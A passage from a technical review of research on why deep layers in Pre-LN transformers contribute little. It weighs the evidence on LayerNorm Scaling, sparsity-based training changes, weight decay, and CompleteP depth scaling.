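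The disagreement about late layers is harder to explain, and the choice of measure accounts for only part of it. Sun and colleagues deleted layers and measured accuracy on ARC-Easy. Kapl and colleagues report benchmark accuracy after skipping layers for the baseline and the grown models, but not for LNS. The depth score also gives little weight to layers that only refine the current prediction, so LNS could have strengthened such layers without raising the score. But stronger refinement should have made provisional predictions match the final one later, and under LNS they matched earlier. The count of matching tokens would still miss late adjustments to exact probabilities.

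### Networks with up to 512 layers

If LNS fixes the weakness of deep layers, it should help most in very deep networks. *LayerRoPE* compares six methods in networks of 48 to 512 layers. The residual stream has 128 dimensions, so even the deepest network has only 111 million parameters. Each network was trained on 2.6 billion tokens.

At a shared learning rate of 0.001, LNS got worse beyond 96 layers, while plain Pre-LN kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse only at 512. LNS still got worse beyond 96 layers when the learning rate was tuned separately at each depth. The tuning runs used only one random start per setting, but the shared-rate runs used two at every depth up to 384 and showed the same pattern.

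Calculations for untrained 512-layer networks show that the second half of the layers produces about 50% of the final vector's variance under Pre-LN, but only about 9% under LNS. Extra layers in an LNS network therefore contribute little at the start of training, which could explain why the loss stops falling but not why it rises.

A 512-layer network with such a narrow residual stream is very different from any practical language model, and the narrowness may itself cause problems. The released models in the removal experiments had at most 80 layers, a depth at which LNS had not begun to degrade. The result is still evidence against LNS as a general remedy for depth, because LNS broke down at a smaller depth than Pre-LN, which it is meant to improve.

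### Smaller tests in other training recipes

*IMU-1* tests LNS in an 8-layer model with 70 million parameters. Adding LNS alone lowered the training loss from 3.247 to 3.235, a reduction of about 1.2% in perplexity. Adding QK normalization alone lowered it to 3.227.

This experiment also weakly tests the idea that LNS is an indirect form of QK normalization. If it were, using both should lower the loss by less than the sum of their separate reductions. Combining them with two other changes to attention lowered the loss by 0.053, slightly more than 0.047, the sum of the four separate reductions. This is evidence against a large overlap, but the changes may interact in other ways, and there is no run with only LNS and QK normalization. The paper also reports the loss of the combined design as 3.194 in one comparison and 3.250 in another, a difference almost five times the effect of LNS.

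The full *IMU-1* model has 430 million parameters and 30 layers and uses LNS throughout. Its loss was 2.328 with all the architectural and optimization changes and 2.438 without them. No run isolates the effect of LNS at this depth, although the paper suggests that the effect may grow in deeper networks.

*SiameseNorm* reports that one attempt to control the growth of the residual stream, which did not use LNS, worsened perplexity by 0.4. It added a normalization just after the token vectors enter a 16-layer Pre-LN network with 1.3 billion parameters. This raised the stream's initial length from about 2 to 45, and the length then stayed nearly flat across the layers. Keeping the length flat is therefore not enough to improve a network. The larger starting vector also made the early layers' outputs smaller relative to the stream, which LNS does not do to the first layer.

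*SiameseNorm* uses a two-stream design in which normalization holds one stream at a fixed size. The design multiplies updates to that stream by 1/√(l+1), a factor that shrinks with depth, and this improved perplexity from 10.68 to 10.43. Large updates can destabilize such a stream, so the factor solves a different problem than LNS does.

### What training does with the scaling

*LayerRoPE* measures how far a trained LNS network cancels the factor 1/√l by enlarging its learned gains. In a 24-layer model with 1.3 billion parameters, the factor alone would reduce the last layer's input to 20% of the first layer's. After training, the combined effect of factor and gain at the attention input never fell below about 75% of its first-layer value, which requires the last layer's gain to be at least 3.7 times the first layer's. At the MLP input, the combined effect fell in the middle layers and then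 recovered.

Training therefore cancels much of the scaling, at least for attention. Some difference remains, because the gains in the matching Pre-LN model also grew, to about twice the first layer's by the end. The final variance of the stream was still about 3.5 times as large under Pre-LN as under LNS. The scaling factor may matter mostly before the gains have grown. That would fit the finding that scaled initialization, which acts only at the start, achieves most of the improvement in perplexity.

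Large released models often learn to scale their normalization with depth, but in the opposite direction to LayerNorm Scaling. *LayerRoPE* examines the gains in 16 models with roughly 3 to 20 billion parameters. In Llama-2-7B, the average gain before the MLP rises almost steadily with depth. Most of the other models also show a trend with depth in the size or direction of these gains, but Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 7B show no clear trend. Gains before attention have no clear trend in the Pre-LN models. In Gemma 2 and GLM-4, which normalize both the input and output of each sublayer, the MLP's output gains rise strongly with depth.

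Such gains could help the outputs of late layers grow with the residual stream, but the gains alone don't determine how large those outputs are, because the next weight matrix can be smaller by the same factor.

The method in *LayerRoPE* shrinks the inputs of late sublayers, as LNS does, but enlarges their outputs by a learned multiplier. This multiplier is 6 to 25 times as large in the last layer as in the first. In a Pre-LN network with 1.3 billion parameters, the method gave the residual stream after the last layer four times the variance of plain Pre-LN and 14 times that of LNS. At 6.7 billion parameters, it reached a loss of 2.377, lower than both plain Pre-LN and LNS. A model can evidently predict well with a high-variance residual stream, which is hard to reconcile with the original rationale for LNS. The experiments did not delete any layers, so it is unknown whether the larger late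 outputs make the late layers harder to remove.

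## Training experiments that keep Pre-LN and change something else

Kapl and colleagues had already found that their depth-grown models use their late layers more, even though they keep Pre-LN. This is evidence against the idea that Pre-LN alone makes deep layers idle, however a network is trained. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) tried other changes, including stronger weight decay, longer training texts and different layer designs. They start from the same explanation of weak deep layers as *The Curse of Depth*, which two of them also worked on.

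### Models with 12 to 32 layers

Muhtar and colleagues first trained Pre-LN models with four different depths on 10 billion tokens each. All had a stream of 2,048 entries, and each depth got the best of five learning rates. The group scored the layers in three ways:

- The causal score is based on the skipping procedure of Csordás and colleagues. It averages how much the later layers' outputs change when the model skips a layer.
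- The permutation score is the average relative change in loss when two layers trade places, so a low score means that layers are interchangeable.
- The usefulness score is the share of "effective" layers. The group replaced each layer with the linear map that best predicts its output from its input, and called the layer effective if the loss rose by more than 10%.

| Layers | Parameters | Effective layers | Perplexity | HellaSwag |
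|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 billion | 12 | 13.72 | 47.2 |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13 | 13.65 | 47.2 |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 15 | 13.53 | 47.5 |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 18 | 13.47 | 48.6 |

Adding twenty layers produced only six more effective layers and lowered perplexity by only 1.8%, though perplexity improved with each increase in depth. The deepest model had only about 4 training tokens per parameter, compared with 11 for the shallowest, so some of its layers may have needed longer training.

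The paper's text gives a usefulness score of 0.75 for 12 layers, but the table lists all 12 layers as effective, which would be a score of 1. The text's figures of 0.75 and 0.53 reappear later for 16 and 32 layers at equal model size, so the earlier figures may have come from that comparison.

The intact models have a loss of about 2.6, so a layer counts as "effective" only if replacing it raises perplexity by roughly 30%. Muhtar and colleagues write that layers fall clearly on one side of the threshold or the other. But in their own check on a 32-layer model, 23 layers pass a threshold of 5%, 18 pass 10% and 14 pass 20%, which leaves nine layers between the 5% and 20% thresholds.

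The causal score also fell with depth, but part of the fall comes from its formula, which divides the average over layers by the square root of the number of layers. Going from 12 to 32 layers therefore lowers the score by 39% even if the average effect of skipping a layer stays the same.

The most direct support for the near-identity theory is that J − I, the part of a layer's Jacobian that differs from the identity, got smaller with depth. The group measured its size as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which includes the many small entries that are hard to see in a heatmap. Trained Pre-LN layers therefore seem to move towards the identity, but the layers that do so may still be important for the prediction.

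### Four ways to change how layers are used

Muhtar and colleagues then kept the depth at 16 layers and made other changes, which they group under "sparsity", their broad term for anything that reduces how many weights, positions or parts of the network interact.

| Change | Last-layer variance | Perplexity | Effective layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 0 to 0.1 | lower | 15.63 to 14.83 | 12 to 13 |
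| Weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 | lower | 14.83 to 15.55 | 13 to 11 |
| Text length from 256 to 2,048 tokens | lower | 18.51 to 14.51 | 11 to 13 |
| Text length from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens | lower | 14.51 to 16.30 | 13 to 12 |
| One shared set of keys and values instead of 16 | about half | 14.52 to 14.47 | 13 to 14 |
| Mixture of experts, 1 billion active parameters | about a third | 14.52 to 13.82 | 13 to 15 |
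| Mixture of experts, 400 million active parameters | about a sixth | 17.56 to 15.89 | 14 to 15 |

**Weight decay** shrinks every weight at each training step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, a weight loses 0.01% of its size per step. Weights rarely reach exactly zero this way, so the group counted a weight as sparse if its magnitude was below a small threshold. At a decay of 3.0, training collapsed and perplexity rose to 773. Even then, 10 of the 16 layers still counted as effective under the usefulness score, so a high score does not mean that a network works.

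**Longer training texts** made attention more concentrated, with more weights close to zero, whether the models were tested on short or long texts. But every model trained on 5 billion tokens in batches of 256 texts, so longer texts meant fewer training steps. The model with 256-token texts took about 76,000 steps, while the one with 8,192-token texts took about 2,400, including a 1,000-step warm-up. Muhtar and colleagues attribute the poor result at 8,192 tokens to "over-dampening", or too little variance, but too few training steps would be a simpler explanation.

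**Grouped-query attention** lets several attention heads share the same keys and values, which saves memory. The models with shared keys and values had slightly fewer parameters and trained on up to 12% more tokens to equalize computation. The extra training could easily account for a 0.3% improvement in perplexity.

**A mixture of experts** replaces each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The larger model had 64 experts per layer and used eight for each token. It had about 7 billion parameters, compared with roughly 1 billion in the ordinary model, so it should predict better whether or not it makes better use of its deep layers. It also trained at a lower learning rate (0.0004 instead of 0.001), which may also have reduced the variance.

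A difference of one effective layer means little, because the 16-layer design with 1,024-token texts has 12 effective layers in some of the paper's tables and 13 in others. The causal and permutation scores are somewhat better evidence, because they mostly changed in the same direction. With weight decay of 0.1 instead of none, the causal score rose from 0.25 to 0.31 and the permutation score from 0.41 to 0.52. Training conditions therefore seem to affect how much layers matter in a Pre-LN network, though less than the placement of normalization did in Li and colleagues' small matched pair.

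### The combined recipe

The paper's main result is a gain of 4.6 points in average accuracy on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions. Muhtar and colleagues began with a 16-layer model, doubled its depth while narrowing it to keep 1.2 billion parameters, and then added the changes one after another.

| Model | Average accuracy | Effective layers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 39.5 | 12 of 16 |
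| 32 layers | 39.0 | 17 of 32 |
| With 4,096-token texts | 40.0 | 19 of 32 |
| With weight decay of 0.3 as well | 41.4 | 20 of 32 |
| With grouped-query attention and experts as well | 44.1 | 24 of 32 |

More than half of the gain, 2.7 points, comes from the last step. The group describes the parameter budget as constant, but this holds only for the parameters active at each token. The dimensions in the paper's appendix imply about 7.7 billion parameters in the experts alone.

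The earlier steps are more informative because they raise accuracy by 2.4 points without enlarging the 32-layer model. But the comparison lacks a 16-layer model trained with the same recipe. Such a model might have gained as much, and the recipe would then be a better way to train any network, not specifically a way to use more layers.

### Was variance the cause?

In each experiment, Muhtar and colleagues varied a setting such as weight decay or text length, and both the variance and the layers' importance changed. This design cannot separate the effect of variance from the effect of the setting itself. For instance, stronger weight decay changes how far each update moves the weights relative to their size, which can affect learning at any variance. The group is careful about this in places, describing lower variance as "associated with" better use of depth.

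In several experiments, lower variance did not come with more useful layers. Variance kept falling when weight decay rose to 1.0 and when texts grew to 8,192 tokens, but the number of effective layers fell too. Scaled initialization reduced the last layer's variance from about 3,000 to 2,000 but left the usefulness score at 0.81, with a slightly worse loss. An intermediate variance may be best, but the paper gives no way to predict its value. Without such a prediction, "over-dampening" can explain any case in which lower variance fails to help.

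The results in *LayerRoPE* are more damaging to the Pre-LN explanation, because its method outperformed plain Pre-LN while raising the residual stream's variance to as much as 100 times that of its baselines. To explain this, the paper proposes that each layer needs to scale what it reads and writes to suit its depth, and that the size of the stream matters less.

Muhtar and colleagues also prove that sparsity slows the growth of variance, but their proof uses a network without normalization, which they present as a simplified transformer. In a Pre-LN network, normalization stops a larger residual stream from producing larger outputs, so the proof omits the step under debate.

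### The dispute over weight decay

Csordás and colleagues suspect, as Figliolia and Millidge do, that weight decay keeps late layers weak by penalizing the larger weights they would need to match the growing residual stream. Csordás and colleagues did not check this by training models with different amounts of weight decay.

The experiment by Muhtar and colleagues comes close to testing the argument, and the result goes against it. If weight decay were limiting what late layers contribute, removing it should have made layers matter more, but all three scores were lower without it than with the common setting of 0.1.

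The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because weight decay acts on every layer. Suppose it halves the length of every sublayer's output. The stream is mostly a sum of those outputs, so its length also halves, and each layer's relative contribution barely changes. Weight decay weakens late layers only if it limits the growth of their outputs more than it limits the growth of early layers' outputs. Muhtar and colleagues report the stream's variance and scores averaged over all layers, neither of which shows whether this happens. At a decay of 1.0, the causal score fell to 0.20 and only 11 layers remained effective, so strong weight decay may well have the effect that Csordás and colleagues describe.

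Figliolia and Millidge note that training recipes typically exempt the learned gains of output normalizations from weight decay. If a recipe also exempts the gains in Pre-LN, training can avoid the penalty by increasing those gains, which enlarges a sublayer's input, and therefore its output, without enlarging its weight matrices. *LayerRoPE* found that such gains often increase with depth in released models.

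The better perplexity with a weight decay of 0.1 may have nothing to do with depth. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) argue in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* that weight decay helps language models by changing the course of noisy optimization, which lowers the training loss and makes training more stable. But *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary language models with 1 billion parameters gained nothing from weight decay on 96 billion tokens of unrepeated text. They converged faster without it, although their weights grew larger. That run was about 19 times as long as the weight-decay runs of Muhtar and colleagues.

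In theory, weight decay limits the stream's size. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the stream's size in a Pre-LN network of depth D has an upper bound that grows like (1 + C)ᴰ, where C depends on the weight decay. The bound allows exponential growth when weight decay is too weak to keep the weights small, but the stream may grow more slowly than the bound. As calculated earlier, it cannot grow exponentially when layer outputs have limited length.

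Figliolia and Millidge tried to make it easier for late layers to match the stream's size by letting each output scale with the stream. Their simplest version multiplied a sublayer's output by the stream's current size. This made training highly unstable, because early outputs point largely along the stream, so each layer multiplied the stream's length. Their final design, NAG, removes the part of each output that points along the stream, so that a layer mainly changes the stream's direction. NAG performed better than ordinary transformers, with the largest gains in the deepest models. This fits the view that late layers need help matching the stream, but NAG also changes the direction of the outputs and adds new controls on their size, so the result does not isolate the effect of weight decay.

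A cleaner experiment would exempt only the late layers from weight decay and measure their outputs relative to the stream.

### CompleteP

A different explanation for weak deep layers is that the settings used to train shallow networks do not suit deep ones. Dey, Zhang and colleagues develop it in *Don't be lazy*. Their method, CompleteP, keeps Pre-LN and multiplies each sublayer's output by a number that shrinks with the depth L of the whole network:

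x ← x + (L₀/L)^α · F(LN(x)), with α = 1

L₀ is the depth of a small reference model, here two layers. In a 32-layer network, every output is multiplied by 1/16, regardless of layer. LayerNorm Scaling instead scales a sublayer's input, by a factor that differs between early and late layers.

The exponent α has to lie between 1/2 and 1. *MuCon* (2026) derives the lower limit. If L independent outputs of equal variance are each multiplied by 1/L^α, their total variance is proportional to L^(1−2α), which stays bounded as the network gets deeper only if α is at least 1/2. If α were above 1, the layers' contributions would vanish in very deep networks unless their outputs grew to compensate.

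The learning rate must make each layer contribute about 1/L of the total change in the stream at a training step. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η, and the multiplier reduces the effect of that move to η/L^α. For this effect to scale as 1/L, the learning rate must be proportional to L^(α−1). With α = 1/2, a network four times as deep needs half the learning rate. With α = 1, the learning rate doesn't need to change with depth. The only other depth adjustment in CompleteP is to ε, a small constant in Adam's denominator.

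Both choices keep an untrained network stable, and the case for α = 1 concerns what the layers can learn. Dey and colleagues consider a toy layer that multiplies its input by two weights, w₁ and w₂. When both weights change, the product changes by

w₂·Δw₁ + w₁·Δw₂ + Δw₁·Δw₂

A linear approximation around the starting weights would give the first two terms. The last term is the joint effect of the two changes. Each Δw is proportional to L^(α−1), so the size of the joint effect relative to the other terms is also proportional to L^(α−1). With α = 1/2, this relative size falls by a factor of five between 4 and 100 layers, while with α = 1 it doesn't change with depth.

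A layer whose joint effects vanish is "lazy", meaning that it learns almost as if its output depended linearly on its weights. The usefulness score tests whether a layer is linear in its input, not its weights, so a lazy layer might still not be replaceable by a linear map.

### Results of CompleteP

Dey and colleagues trained Pre-LN networks with 2 to 128 layers on 300 million tokens. They compared CompleteP with α = 1/2 and with μP, a set of rules that adjusts training settings for a network's width but not its depth. The best learning rate stayed the same across depths only under CompleteP.

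The largest models had 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the token vectors, and trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The group chose the settings on two-layer networks and reused them for the deeper ones. The table gives the loss on held-out text for two models of about the same size, one with 32 layers and a much narrower one with 179.

| Method | 32 layers | 179 layers |
|---|---|---|
| μP (no adjustment for depth) | 2.302 | 2.386 |
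| α = 1/2 | 2.326 | 2.417 |
| CompleteP (α = 1) | 2.286 | 2.330 |

CompleteP's perplexity was 1.6% lower than μP's at 32 layers and about 5% lower at 179. Dey and colleagues estimate that CompleteP needs 11.8% less computation than μP to reach the same perplexity at 32 layers, and 34.4% less at 179. Smaller models trained on 200 tokens per parameter also did best with CompleteP, but the advantage was very small at ordinary depths. With 24 layers and 300 million parameters, CompleteP's loss was 2.443, compared with 2.451.

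The 179-layer network still predicts worse than the 32-layer one. Its loss is 0.084 higher under μP and 0.044 higher under CompleteP, so about half of the disadvantage of extreme depth in this comparison came from training settings that did not suit it. The rest may come from the deeper network's narrower stream, which has 832 entries instead of 1,984.

The settings came from two-layer networks, so tuning the learning rate separately for each deep network might have narrowed the gaps. Dey and colleagues attribute CompleteP's growing advantage to μP's settings becoming less suitable as depth increases. Avoiding that tuning is valuable, but the computation saved does not measure how many more layers the network uses. The paper's main comparisons cover loss and benchmark accuracy, not the effect of removing layers.

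*Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) supports the rule with a different family of optimizers, those based on Muon. In a GPT-2-style transformer, the best learning rate stayed stable as depth changed under CompleteP-style scaling but shifted under α = 1/2-type scaling. The paper attributes the difference to the same joint effect, which arises when a sublayer contains more than one weight matrix.

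### A cause other than normalization

The toy calculation behind CompleteP contains no normalization, so a network could have lazy layers wherever its normalization is placed. On this account, removable layers would still result from inadequate training, but the cause would be how the size of outputs and updates changes with depth.

The results in *Don't be lazy* also count against the idea that controlling the residual stream's growth is enough. Setting α = 1/2 keeps the stream's initial variance bounded at any depth, but it did worse than μP, which lets the stream grow. Dey and colleagues liken LayerNorm Scaling to setting α = 1/2, but the two differ too much for the result to apply directly to LayerNorm Scaling.

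CompleteP also makes layers start closer to the identity. If the outputs before scaling are as large as the token's initial vector, each sublayer in a 32-layer CompleteP network starts with a contribution about 1/16 as long as the stream. In an ordinary Pre-LN network of that depth, even the last sublayer starts at about 1/8. The CompleteP network still predicts better, as did the KEEL network, whose initial contributions were also small. Small contributions at the start of training evidently don't prevent good prediction if the updates are the right size.

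*Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. It reports that keeping the stream bounded is necessary for stable training but not sufficient for good use of depth. On difficult Sudoku puzzles, a design that combines pre-normalization with scaled outputs kept improving until it used almost twice as much computation as the point where a post-normalized design stopped improving. However, a late pass in a looped model uses the same weights as the earlier passes, so it cannot be undertrained in the way that a separate late layer can.
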